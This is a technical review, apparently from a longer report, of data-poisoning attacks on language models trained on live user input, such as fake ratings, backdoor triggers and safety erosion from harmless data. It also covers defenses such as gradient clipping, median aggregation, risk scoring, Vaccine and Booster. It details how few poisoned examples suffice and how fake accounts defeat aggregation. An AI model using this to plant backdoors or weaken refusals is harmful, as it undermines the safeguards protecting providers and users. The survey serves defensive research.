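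Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied a hostile user who can only write prompts and rate the answers. The attacker prompts the model to sometimes produce a chosen false statement, then rates that statement highly. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, on 2,000 rated examples, 10% of them from the attacker. On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the model chose the false description 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack, up from 5%.

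The attack was much weaker on open-ended questions. With up to 5,000 training examples, the model went back to its earlier answers about the animal even when 40% of the data was poisoned. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the false claims appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was an exception, since with the original 10% of the data poisoned, a security flaw the attacker favored appeared in 60% of the model's open-ended solutions.

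Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a behavior the model already knows than to override its knowledge. They didn't test refusals, but a chat model generally knows how to comply with requests, so weakening refusals may be more like the code result than the invented-animal result.

Hillel and colleagues also repeated the experiment with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of answers, and reported rates of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. They call this comparable to the main result, although both rates are far below 51%. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) offers a possible explanation. With 10% poisoned pairs, models learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all the training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts. Direct preference optimization widens the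 gap in likelihood between two answers without necessarily making the preferred one likely. The choice of training method could therefore matter more than Hillel and colleagues conclude.

Reward models can amplify a small amount of poisoned data. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added poisoned pairs amounting to 1–5% of two preference datasets, one built from Reddit votes. The reward model then scored answers that praised or criticized a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola, above the originally preferred answers in 80–95% of comparisons. In most experiments, one round of training against this reward model at least doubled the frequency of such answers. These attackers could write the answers themselves, so they had more power than someone who only rates a chatbot's replies.

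### Poison count against poison share

Having clean data from millions of users may not protect a provider's model from a small amount of bad data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They inserted documents that taught the models a backdoor, a behavior that appears only after a trigger phrase, which in this case was producing gibberish. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

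They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request, using 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data made little difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly when they trained it through OpenAI's service.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose each poisoned example pushes the model toward the harmful behavior by $a$, and each clean example pushes it back by $b$. In one pass through $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, with learning rate $\eta$ and batches of $B$ examples, the total push is about

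$$\frac{\eta}{B}\,(n_p a - n_c b)$$

Adding clean data means more training steps, so it doesn't shrink the contribution of the poisoned examples. It helps only if training on it counteracts their effect. If $b$ is a thousandth of $a$, it takes 250,000 clean examples to offset 250 poisoned ones, and if $b$ is zero, no amount of clean data is enough. Clean conversations without the trigger should have little effect on what the model does after the trigger. Hillel and colleagues propose a similar explanation for why 100 poisoned ratings remained effective among 10,000 clean ones in their study.

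The model is too simple because it ignores forgetting. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened their backdoors. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), poisoned examples taught models to reply to "Michael" in German. With 500 poisoned examples and batches of 128, adding clean data weakened the effect once batches averaged less than one poisoned example, which means a dataset of more than 64,000 examples. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the effect survived up to 400,000 clean examples.

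The number of examples an attack needs also varies greatly. *PoisonForge* (2026) trained 12 models to insert biased content when given one particular task, and 10 examples were often enough.

| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Share of training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13B model | 250 | 0.00016% of tokens | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Hillel and colleagues, false financial news | 100 | 1% | 73% false choices, against 34% without poison |
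| *PoisonForge*, average of 12 models | 10 | 1% | 38.8% success |
| *Homeopathic Learning*, Qwen3-8B | 400 | 0.4% | No German replies |
| *Homeopathic Learning*, Gemma-3-4b | 1,500 | 5% | 4.7% German replies at the peak |

These experiments measured different behaviors, so the percentages can't be ranked. Neither 250 examples nor any particular percentage is a safe limit for every service.

Souly and colleagues didn't study preference feedback or complex behaviors, or test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives realistic safety training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed backdoors through three later stages of training. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the attack still worked on 20% of prompts, counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. At 0.01% and below, the trigger fired on at most 1.4% of prompts. Very small doses can therefore fail, but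 this doesn't contradict the earlier result on document counts, because the lower rates also meant fewer poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues also tested only backdoors. Examples of refusal directly oppose a general loss of refusals, so $b$ should be larger in that case. When *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) raised the poisoned share from 5% to 50% with other settings fixed, an undefended model became steadily more harmful. But the number of poisoned examples also rose, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

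For a chatbot, deciding which data counts as clean may be the bigger problem, since most conversations contain no refusals. Qi and colleagues weakened safety alignment by training on ordinary instructions, and Khattar and colleagues found a similar effect with rewards. For such data $b$ is negative, so the supposedly clean majority adds to the damage instead of diluting it.

The harmful share also depends on whether the provider counts all messages or only those selected for training. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart, but Han and colleagues increased the share of hearts to 10% in a dataset of a million examples. If those 100,000 hearts were all distinct, they came from about 100 million messages. A thousand fake hearts would be 0.001% of the messages but about 1% of the positive examples. A service that learns from rare feedback should therefore measure the harmful ratio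 after selecting its training data.

### Limiting each user's influence

The most direct defense is to limit how many examples each account can contribute. If an attack needs 250 examples and the limit is five per account per update, the attacker needs 50 accounts. Alternatively, one account could contribute five examples to each of 50 updates, which takes just over two days if the provider trains every hour. The limit should therefore also cover a longer period.

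A limit on examples doesn't restrict how strongly each one affects the weights. For that, the provider can compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each user and clip it, which means shrinking it whenever its length exceeds a limit $C$:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)$$

No user can then move the average by more than $C/n$. Another option is to take the median of the users' values for each weight instead of the mean.

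Suppose nine users push a weight by +0.1 and one pushes it by −5. The mean is −0.41, so one user has reversed the direction of the update. The median is 0.1, the same as it would be without the tenth user. If each push is clipped to a maximum size of 0.2, the hostile push becomes −0.2 and the mean is 0.07.

Now suppose that six of the ten accounts are fake and each push by −5, while the four honest users each push by +0.1. The two middle values are both −5, so the median is the attacker's full −5, which is worse than the ordinary mean of −2.96. The clipped mean is −0.08, which is in the wrong direction but small.

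| Fake accounts out of ten | Mean | Median | Mean with clipping at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.41 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 4 | −1.94 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| 6 | −2.96 | −5 | −0.08 |

The median resists a larger minority of fake accounts than clipping does but fails abruptly once they are half of the total. A provider could combine the two methods, which would limit the median to −0.2 in the last case. It could also make accounts harder to fake, for example by learning only from paying customers or from accounts older than a few months. This would exclude many honest people, and someone with a hundred old accounts could still attack the model.

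The median also discards legitimate input from small groups of users. If one user in ten writes in Welsh and only that user's data affects a particular weight, the other nine users' updates to that weight are close to zero. The median is then close to zero too, so the model would learn little Welsh. It would also learn little from a rare but valid complaint that it refuses harmless questions about medicines.

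More fundamentally, these methods assume that most users reinforce good behavior. OpenAI's trial users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, so a median of their preferences could have favored flattery too. Limiting each user's influence protects against a few unusual contributors, but it can't correct a reward that leads most honest users to reinforce bad behavior.

An exact median also takes more memory than normal training, because it needs every user's value for each weight, while normal training adds up the gradients as it goes. At two bytes per weight, one gradient for a model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes, so gradients from 1,000 users would take 16 terabytes. For a LoRA adapter with 20 million weights, the total would be only 40 gigabytes.

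#### Federated instruction tuning

In federated learning, each user's device trains a copy of the model on local data and sends back only the change in its weights, $\Delta_i$. The server combines the changes, usually in proportion to the number of examples $n_i$ on each device:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \sum_i \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}\,\Delta_i$$

Federated instruction tuning trains the shared model this way on example requests and answers, usually with LoRA adapters because they take little compute to train and little bandwidth to send. The server receives a separate change from each user, so it can clip the changes or take their median without computing anything extra. It should also limit $n_i$, the number of examples user $i$ reports, since a hostile device can falsely report a million.

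Privacy makes the defense harder in other ways. The provider can't screen conversations that stay on users' devices. Some systems also encrypt the changes so that the server learns only their sum, so it can't take an ordinary median. A hostile participant also controls the training on their own device, so they can send an invented change or, unlike a chatbot user, alter the loss to try to evade the perplexity check of Antonelli and colleagues.

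Combining LoRA adapters creates a mathematical problem too, because an adapter's effect is the product of two matrices, and averaging each matrix separately isn't the same as averaging the products. If one user's matrices are the single numbers 1 and 1, and another's are −1 and −1, both adapters have the effect $1 \times 1 = (-1)\times(-1) = 1$. But the averaged matrices are 0 and 0, so the combined adapter does nothing. Taking the median of each matrix has the same flaw. The server can avoid this by multiplying each user's matrices before combining them, but then it has to handle many more numbers.

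A harmful change needn't be unusually large. Honest users who write in different languages and about different subjects produce quite different changes, and a modest change toward compliance with harmful requests could fall within that range. Clipping would leave it intact, and many such changes from fake accounts could shift the median without any obvious outliers.

### Poison spread over a long series of updates

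All these methods combine the data for a single update, but a hostile group can contribute to one update after another. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyze a model that learns from a series of $T$ datasets, which they call tasks. For each task, the system looks for weights that fit the new data and stay close to the previous weights $w_{t-1}$:

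$$w_t = \arg\min_{w}\; \Big[\, L_t(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(w - w_{t-1})^{\top} H_t\,(w - w_{t-1}) \Big]$$

Here $L_t(w)$ is the average loss on the new dataset. The second term penalizes movement away from the old weights, and the matrix $H_t$ sets the strength of the penalty in each direction. The defender chooses $H_t$, and the attacker alters the data.

Hu and Duan study when the error is guaranteed to approach zero as the number of tasks grows. This depends on how many tasks the attacker poisons, how large each change can be and whether the changes are in a consistent direction. If the attacker changes a constant fraction of tasks in a consistent direction, no method of this type can guarantee that the error approaches zero, even when the size of each change is bounded, because the system cannot reliably distinguish the attack from a real change in the data. A guarantee is also impossible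 if the attacker can frequently add unlimited random noise.

Frequency here means the share of tasks that are poisoned, not the share of examples. If a provider trains every hour and a few hostile accounts contribute every hour, every task is poisoned, however small the accounts' share of each one. Shared updates could therefore easily fall into the case where the theory gives no guarantee. Such an attack could still fail, because a very small influence on each update might cause only a very small error, and the theory concerns prediction error in general rather than refusals.

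If the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks $K$, a defense can work even against very large changes. Hu and Duan compare the last two weight updates in a way that removes the influence of earlier tasks. If the resulting score is far above its recent average, the system discards both updates. For linear models, the error after $T$ tasks is at most proportional to $K^2/T$. With 10 poisoned tasks, this ratio is 1 after 100 tasks and 0.01 after 10,000.

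In image classification tests with 10 of 100 tasks poisoned, the method detected every attack. In the test with a pretrained model, accuracy alone did not clearly reveal the poisoning, so a provider that watched only average performance could easily have missed it.

Against frequent but bounded random noise, the defense instead strengthens the penalty in the directions where the model is most sensitive. This speeds up convergence in theory and worked better than two standard methods on images. One of them, replay, resisted occasional attacks better than a plain penalty on weight changes but did worse against frequent ones.

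Applying the detection method to language models would require approximations. The full version stores three $p \times p$ matrices, where $p$ is the number of weights. For an adapter with 20 million weights, that is about $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ numbers in total. Keeping only the diagonals reduces this to a small multiple of $p$, but the proof for linear models doesn't show that the diagonal version would still detect an attack on refusals.

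## Screening and weighting data that nobody has vetted

Limits on each user's influence work without anyone inspecting what users wrote. A more obvious defense is to inspect the data and remove harmful examples before the model trains on it. This is not enough by itself because it relies on three assumptions that are each partly wrong: that a filter can recognize harmful examples, that it can judge each one separately, and that the examples that pass do no damage.

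### Recognizing harmful examples

Filters can work well, as Feng and colleagues found when they screened users' messages. But Nguyen and colleagues cite work in which disguised harmful data passed moderation filters.

When a large stream of inputs is mostly harmless, even an excellent filter can flag mostly harmless inputs, and too many to check by hand. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a chatbot receives 1,000,000 inputs a day and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are harmful. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful inputs misses 10. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless inputs, it discards 9,990 of them, so about 91% of what it discards is harmless. Checking all 10,980 flagged inputs at a minute each would take 183 hours a day. In a fine-tuning service with the same false-alarm rate, a customer with 1,000 harmless examples would lose about 10 of them, which someone could check by hand.

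The filter would probably raise more false alarms on nurses asking about overdoses and novelists asking about poisons than on people asking for recipes. The model would then learn least from the harmless questions it is most likely to refuse, which could make over-refusal worse.

The importance of the 10 missed examples depends on the kind of update:

- With per-request updates, they affect at most 10 answers. But each missed input may be all the data in its update, so the filter gives those answers no protection.
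- With personal updates, one missed example in each of 10 adapters would probably do little. Ten in the same adapter are more serious, since Qi and colleagues needed only 10 to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety alignment. Those 10 were the whole dataset. In an adapter that trains on 50 messages a day, they would be 20% of one day's data.
- With a shared update, they are about 0.001% of the day's remaining data and may have no visible effect. After 25 days, though, 250 have passed, which is the number Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor. Unrelated harmful requests wouldn't add up in this way, but examples from a coordinated group might.

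A user who wants to evade a filter can keep trying, so the filter's misses aren't random, and all 10 may come from that one user. The worse cases for personal and shared updates are therefore also the more realistic ones under attack.

### Judging one example at a time

In some attacks, no single training example contains anything harmful for a filter to detect. Nguyen and colleagues cite an attack that trained a model only on harmless prompts and a safeguarded model's answers to them.

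The damage an example does can also depend on the training that came before it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly, a public collection of instructions and answers, and tracked its weights throughout. They had already trained a copy of the model on harmful data and recorded the direction in which its weights moved, the danger direction $V_{\text{danger}}$. They then measured how far the harmless training had moved the weights in that direction after $t$ steps:

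$$p(t) = \left\langle \theta_t - \theta_0,\; \frac{V_{\text{danger}}}{\lVert V_{\text{danger}}\rVert} \right\rangle$$

This drift grew quickly at first, from 0 to 6.0, while a safety score for the model's answers fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.0, so a given amount of drift did much more damage late in training than early on. Safety also fell when Wang and colleagues moved the weights directly along the danger direction, without training on the harmless data, which suggests that the drift is a cause of the damage.

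The weights drifted toward danger in all three models tested and on both Dolly and Alpaca, though the sudden late collapse was less consistent. Training on 50,000 Alpaca examples instead of 3,000 increased the final drift from about 8 to 12 and lowered the safety score from 3.8 to −0.3.

With personal or shared updates, the same example could therefore be safe to train on in January and dangerous in June. A filter that uses only the text would score it the same both times. Per-request updates avoid this problem because each one starts from the original weights.

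### Damage from harmless-looking examples

Training in several rounds on harmless data can weaken safety alignment considerably. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on four harmless datasets in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. The attack success rate, averaged over the four stages, was 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, up from 2.1% before training, and 44.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, up from 3.2%. Filtering out harmful content would not have prevented this, because the datasets contained none.

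Bach and colleagues found that the examples with the largest gradients, which change the weights most, did the most harm. In the Dolly dataset, these were often classification tasks and questions with short factual answers. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for examples with mid-sized gradients. Bach and colleagues suggest that a chat model tends to give long answers, so learning to reply in a word or two takes a large change, which may also undo some of its safety alignment.

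The text of an example can still give some warning, however. Wang and colleagues used an existing safety model to rank 5,000 Dolly examples by their text and divided them into five groups of 1,000. Qwen3-8B had an ASR of 59.8% after training on the group that looked riskiest and 5.5% after training on the group that looked safest. But the ASRs for the three groups in between didn't follow the ranking, at 14.9%, 4.6% and 13.8%. A provider could use the ranking to remove the worst fifth of such data, but couldn't rely on it to decide how much to remove.

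### Comparing examples within a batch

Several newer methods estimate an example's effect on the model instead of relying only on its text. Antibody, the defense of Nguyen and colleagues, compares the examples in each training batch. For a prompt $x_i$ with target answer $y_i$, it computes how much more probable the model finds that answer than a standard refusal $y_r$, and turns the result into a weight:

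$$r_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability, $B$ is the number of examples in the batch, and $\tau$, set to 1 in the experiments, controls how sharply the weights differ. An aligned model should be more likely to refuse a harmful request than comply, so a harmful example gets a low score. If a recipe scores 2 and a harmful example scores −3, their weights are 0.993 and 0.007, so the harmful example has almost no influence.

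The weights in a batch always add up to 1, which is a serious limitation for live data. If both examples are harmful and score −3, each gets a weight of 0.5, the same as in ordinary training. If an update trains on a single input, as a per-request update does, that input gets a weight of 1 however harmful it is, so the weighting has no effect.

Antibody also prepares the model beforehand, and this half of the defense doesn't depend on the batch. During safety alignment, it reduces the amount by which the loss on harmful answers can fall within a small distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

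$$L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\lVert\phi-\theta\rVert \le \rho} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi)$$

If this quantity is small, a short step in any direction can make harmful answers only slightly more likely. Another loss term trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated step of harmful training. This also protects the weighting, because the weights depend on the model's own preference for refusals, which harmful training erodes.

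Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples. Preparing the model to limit how much its loss on harmful examples could fall cut its harmful score from 23.9% to 13.0%. Adding the data weights reduced the score to 4.4%, and adding the refusal term reduced it to 1.2%. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 10.9% to 15.1%. The harmful score stayed below 1.3% at every harmful ratio up to 25%, the highest they tested.

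Antibody did much worse on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions that most resembles chatbot data among the four datasets Nguyen and colleagues tested. Its harmful score was 24.2%, compared with 39.5% without a defense and 11.4% for Lisa, a method that repeatedly returns to stored safety examples. The type of data may not fully explain the result, because the model trained on AlpacaEval for 100 passes instead of 20 and the test was run only once. The result is still a better guide to how Antibody would perform on a chatbot than the 1.2% for mathematics.

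Bach and colleagues use the size of the gradient to select examples:

1. The system computes the loss on every example in the batch and drops those more than one standard deviation from the mean, which leaves about 68%.
2. It computes the size of each remaining example's gradient, $G_i = \lVert\nabla_\theta L(x_i, y_i)\rVert$.
3. It trains only on the examples closest to the median gradient, which usually make up 20% of the original batch.

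With this selection, the average ASR fell from 36.7% to 10.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 44.2% to 18.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.6% to 6.0% for Qwen3-4B. Task accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Some of the drop came from using less data, since selecting examples at random lowered Qwen2.5's ASR to 31.1%. Clipping large gradients instead of dropping the examples lowered it only to 31.2%, so removing examples worked better than reducing their influence.

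The order of the datasets also seemed to matter a lot. In two other orders, Llama-3.1-8B's ASR with the selection was 1.0% and 0.8%. A provider that trains on live inputs can't choose the order they arrive in, so it should still take the 18.3% seriously.

Other evidence on gradient size is mixed. Wang and colleagues tested an earlier score that combines gradient size with answer length. On Alpaca with Qwen3-8B, training on the group it rated riskiest gave an ASR of 2.9%, while training on the group it rated safest gave 25.8%. The score treats long answers as risky, whereas Bach and colleagues found short answers more damaging, so this result isn't a fair test of gradient size alone. But Wang and colleagues also found that including gradient size made their own score much less accurate, because it inflated the scores of short answers.

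Bach and colleagues tested only harmless data. Harmful data may cause problems because Antibody's preparation deliberately makes the gradients of harmful examples small. If a provider prepared a model this way and then removed only the examples with large gradients, it could discard ordinary examples and keep harmful ones. Selecting examples near the median might avoid this, but the two methods would need to be tested together.

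### Scoring the current example on its own

The score that Wang and colleagues developed doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. It asks whether training on an example would push the weights toward the danger direction or toward a safety direction, which they obtained by giving the model further safety training. Let $\Delta W_m(z)$ be the change that one gradient step on example $z$ would make to the $m$-th weight matrix. The risk score is

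$$\text{risk}(z) = \sum_m \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z)\rVert},\; \hat V_{\text{danger},m} - \hat V_{\text{safety},m} \right\rangle$$

where the hats mean that each direction has length 1. Dividing by the length of $\Delta W_m(z)$ removes the effect of gradient size, so only the direction of the change counts.

They scored 5,000 Dolly examples, divided them into five groups by risk and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each. From the riskiest group to the safest, the attack success rates were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%. The rates followed the predicted order of risk in 10 of 12 tests across three models, two datasets and two versions of the danger direction. Ranking examples by their text with the safety model produced the correct order in one of six tests.

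These results probably overstate how well the method works. It computes gradients at specially chosen points, including a checkpoint from an earlier training run. With a poorly chosen starting point, the ASR for the riskiest group fell from 71.3% to 38.4%. Wang and colleagues normally used the checkpoint where safety was most sensitive to drift, but sometimes used the third or fourth most sensitive when the first didn't rank the data well. A provider scoring live inputs would have to choose a checkpoint before knowing how well it ranked the data.

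The scores transfer between models. Scores from Qwen3-8B also ranked the groups correctly for the 32-billion-parameter version, where the attack success rate fell from 28.9% for the riskiest group to 2.0% for the safest. A provider could therefore reduce computation by scoring inputs with a small model before training a large one.

Instead of discarding risky data, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, change how strongly the model learns from it. Their adaptive regularization combines the usual loss on the target answers, $L_{\text{NLL}}$, with a penalty $L_{\text{KL}}$ for giving different probabilities from the original model. A risk signal $s_t$ between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

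$$L = (1-\beta_t)\,L_{\text{NLL}} + \beta_t\,L_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s_t$$

If $\beta_{\min}$ is 0.1 and $\beta_{\max}$ is 0.9, the target answers have a weight of 0.9 when the risk is zero and 0.1 when it is at its maximum. A false alarm therefore slows learning from a harmless example but doesn't discard it, so the false alarms in the invented chatbot case do much less damage.

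The risk signal can come from a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the model starts its answer. In every model family Goel and colleagues tested, the probe scored a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one in over 90% of pairs. A separate language model can instead judge the answers that the original and current models generate, which takes longer but can catch harm that the probe misses.

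Goel and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples for 20 passes. Ordinary training raised ASR to 96–97%, while adaptive regularization kept it between 1.7% and 9.1%. Most of this protection didn't require a risk signal, since a fixed penalty that mainly protects the first few words of an answer kept ASR between 4.3% and 14.0%. The signal helped more against a backdoor. With the trigger present, Llama-3.1-8B's ASR was 91.7% after ordinary training, 21.0% with the fixed penalty and 3.7% with the adaptive one.

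The method was weaker against training that used 100 examples to give the model an obedient persona. Qwen2.5-7B's ASR rose from 3.4% to 16.0%, compared with 22.8% after ordinary training. The probe may have detected little harm in these examples because the harm was in the persona, not in any particular request. The same could happen with harmless data that gradually weakens refusals. Goel and colleagues report that safety alignment also persisted after harmless training, so the minimum penalty $\beta_{\min}$ may be enough in that case.

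### Running these methods on live inputs

The table compares what each method needs. The time figures for Antibody and gradient selection are measurements from fine-tuning jobs, and the other entries follow from how the methods work.

| Method | Needs other examples? | Extra time during training | Works on text with no separate answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody's weights | Yes, a mixed batch | 77% | No |
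| Gradient selection | Yes, a batch | 50% | Possibly |
| Drift-based risk score | Not after preparation | Two extra gradients per example | Possibly |
| Adaptive regularization with a probe | Not after preparation | One pass through the original model | Probably |
| Adaptive regularization with a judge | No | Two generated answers and a judgment | Probably |

In principle, none of the methods needs the full dataset, but some of their shortcuts do. Goel and colleagues save time by computing the original model's probabilities for the whole training set in advance. With live inputs, the system must compute them as each message arrives. Goel and colleagues also let users smooth the risk signal over successive steps, which suits a fine-tuning job but could be dangerous in a mixed stream. If the smoothed signal keeps 90% of its previous value, a single message with a risk of 1 after a long run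 of harmless messages raises it only to 0.1. With the penalties in the earlier example, the model would still learn from that message with a weight of 0.82.

Text without a separate answer is also a problem for methods other than Antibody. The methods of Bach and Wang can score any text, because any text has a gradient, but both tested examples with answers. Wang and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, their score measures whether the danger-trained model assigns a higher probability to the target text than the safety-trained model does, before they remove the effect of gradient size. A model trained to give harmful answers may not assign a higher probability to a harmful question, so the score could be uninformative when the user types only a question. The probe is better suited to this case because it never uses the answer.

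For per-request updates, the probe is the most promising of these signals, and the provider could use it more simply than Goel and colleagues do. If the risk is high, the system can skip the update and answer with the original weights. This is faster than training with a penalty, and it avoids the wait for a check on the finished update, such as the perplexity check. The provider would still need to test whether the probe works on the long or mixed inputs for which test-time training is most useful.

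Training a personal adapter can wait until night, so the extra time matters less. But a batch from one hostile user may be entirely harmful, and Antibody's weights fail in that case. The provider could instead compare each example with stored harmless ones from other people, without training on those. It could also measure the adapter's total drift toward danger every night, which would catch some of the gradual damage that no single example reveals. Narrow damage of the kind Feng and colleagues found might still go undetected, because a single danger direction is an average over many kinds of harm.

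A shared update has large, mixed batches, so all these methods could run, and the provider could combine them with per-user limits. The main difficulty is that many shared updates train the model on ratings, whereas all four defenses were designed for training it to imitate given answers. Nguyen and colleagues leave preference and reinforcement training to future work. With ratings, the text alone doesn't determine which way an example pushes the model. A harmful answer with a thumbs-down teaches the model to avoid such answers, so a content filter that removed every harmful conversation would also remove useful safety training. Wang and colleagues' risk score might handle this better, because a negative reward reverses the gradient and therefore the sign of the score.

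## Alignment trained to withstand later updates: Vaccine and Booster

Filters and weighting schemes limit what a model learns from each input. A provider can also prepare the model beforehand so that harmful examples that get past a filter do less damage. Antibody does this in its first stage, while two older methods from Georgia Tech, Vaccine and Booster, rely entirely on such preparation.

Hardening a model during alignment suits live updates well. The provider does the extra work before release, so the defense needs no access to user data and doesn't slow down answers. The same hardened model can be the starting point for per-request updates, personal adapters and a shared model. However, the provider has to guess in advance how later training will change the model.

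### Vaccine

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, compared a model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, on its safety training data before and after fine-tuning. The more harmful examples the fine-tuning data contained, the further the activations moved. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, and fine-tuning adds $\Delta W$ to $W$, the output changes from $Wx$ to $Wx + \Delta W x$. Later layers then receive inputs that did not occur during safety training, and the model may fail to refuse harmful requests.

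Vaccine therefore trains refusals while deliberately shifting the activations. It adds a shift $\epsilon_l$ to the output of each layer $l$ and solves

$$\min_{w}\; \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, y_i;\, w, \epsilon)$$

where $x_i$ is a harmful request, $y_i$ is a safe answer and $w$ are the weights. The inner part finds the shift that damages the safe answers most, with a limit $\rho$ on its total length. The outer part finds weights that give the safe answers anyway.

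Finding the exact worst shift would take too long, so Huang and colleagues treat the loss as a straight line near the current activations. The worst shift then points along the gradient:

$$\epsilon_l = \rho\, \frac{\nabla_{e_l} L}{\lVert \nabla_{e_1,\dots,e_L} L \rVert}$$

Here $e_l$ are the activations of layer $l$, and the denominator is the length of the gradient over all the layers. For example, if a network had only two activations, with gradients of 3 and 4, the length would be 5. With $\rho = 2$, the shifts would be 1.2 and 1.6.

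Each training step has four parts:

1. The system runs the model on a batch of harmful requests with safe answers and computes the gradient of the loss for each layer's activations.
2. It scales these gradients to a total length of $\rho$, which gives the shifts.
3. It runs the same batch again with the shifts added and computes the gradient for the weights.
4. It updates the weights and removes the shifts.

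Running every batch twice roughly doubles the training time. On Llama-2-7B, a step took 0.73 seconds instead of 0.37, while memory use hardly changed.

Vaccine's original results were modest. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, most of them film reviews labeled by sentiment, and measured the harmful score with a moderation model. Vaccine lowered the score from 52.6% to 42.8% when 5% of the examples were harmful, but only from 60.0% to 56.6% when 20% were. Even without harmful examples, the model with ordinary alignment scored 48.6% after training on the reviews. Raising $\rho$ from 0.01 to 10 cut the harmful score from 54.4% to 44.2% but also reduced accuracy on the reviews from 94.4% to 89.0%.

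Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Targeted Vaccine* that shifting every layer is unnecessary. The harmful score was 14.6% when they shifted about the first 20 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, but 23.75% when they shifted all of them. The last 10 layers also had small gradients on harmful data, which suggests that they matter less for safety. Their method, T-Vaccine, picks a few layers at random for each step, with a higher chance for layers that have larger gradients on harmful data, and freezes the rest. T-Vaccine needs about 32% less memory than Vaccine, so a 7-billion-parameter model fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes.

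### Booster

Vaccine uses only safe answers. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, also use harmful ones, to rehearse the attack itself. Let $f(w)$ be the loss on refusals and $h(w)$ the loss on harmful answers. Fine-tuning on harmful data lowers $h$, and Booster tries to make it fall slowly:

$$\min_w\; f(w) + \lambda\left[\,h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\right)\right]$$

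The term in brackets is the fall in harmful loss after one simulated step of length $\alpha$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty on this fall. For a short step, the fall is approximately $\alpha\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert$, so Booster in effect penalizes a large gradient of the harmful loss. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the fall is about 0.3 for a gradient of norm 3 and about 0.002 for a gradient of norm 0.02.

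The harmful loss doesn't have to start high. In one test, the Booster model started with a lower harmful loss than the model with ordinary alignment, but its loss fell more slowly and was clearly higher after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning.

For each training step, the system:

1. computes the gradient of the refusal loss on a batch of harmful requests with safe answers;
2. computes the gradient of the harmful loss on a batch of harmful requests with harmful answers;
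3. takes a temporary step of length $\alpha$ that lowers the harmful loss, and computes the harmful gradient again there;
4. goes back to the original weights and updates them with all three gradients.

The update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left[\nabla f(w) + \lambda\left(\nabla h(w) - \nabla h\!\left(w - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\right)\right)\right]$$

The exact formula would also include second derivatives, but Huang and colleagues leave them out because they take far too much computation for a large model. Computing three gradients per step still lengthens the alignment stage from 0.54 hours to 1.86 and adds 8.5 gigabytes of memory. Later fine-tuning takes no longer than before. Fifty harmful examples were enough for a harmful score of 5.1%, but with only 20 the score was 54.0%.

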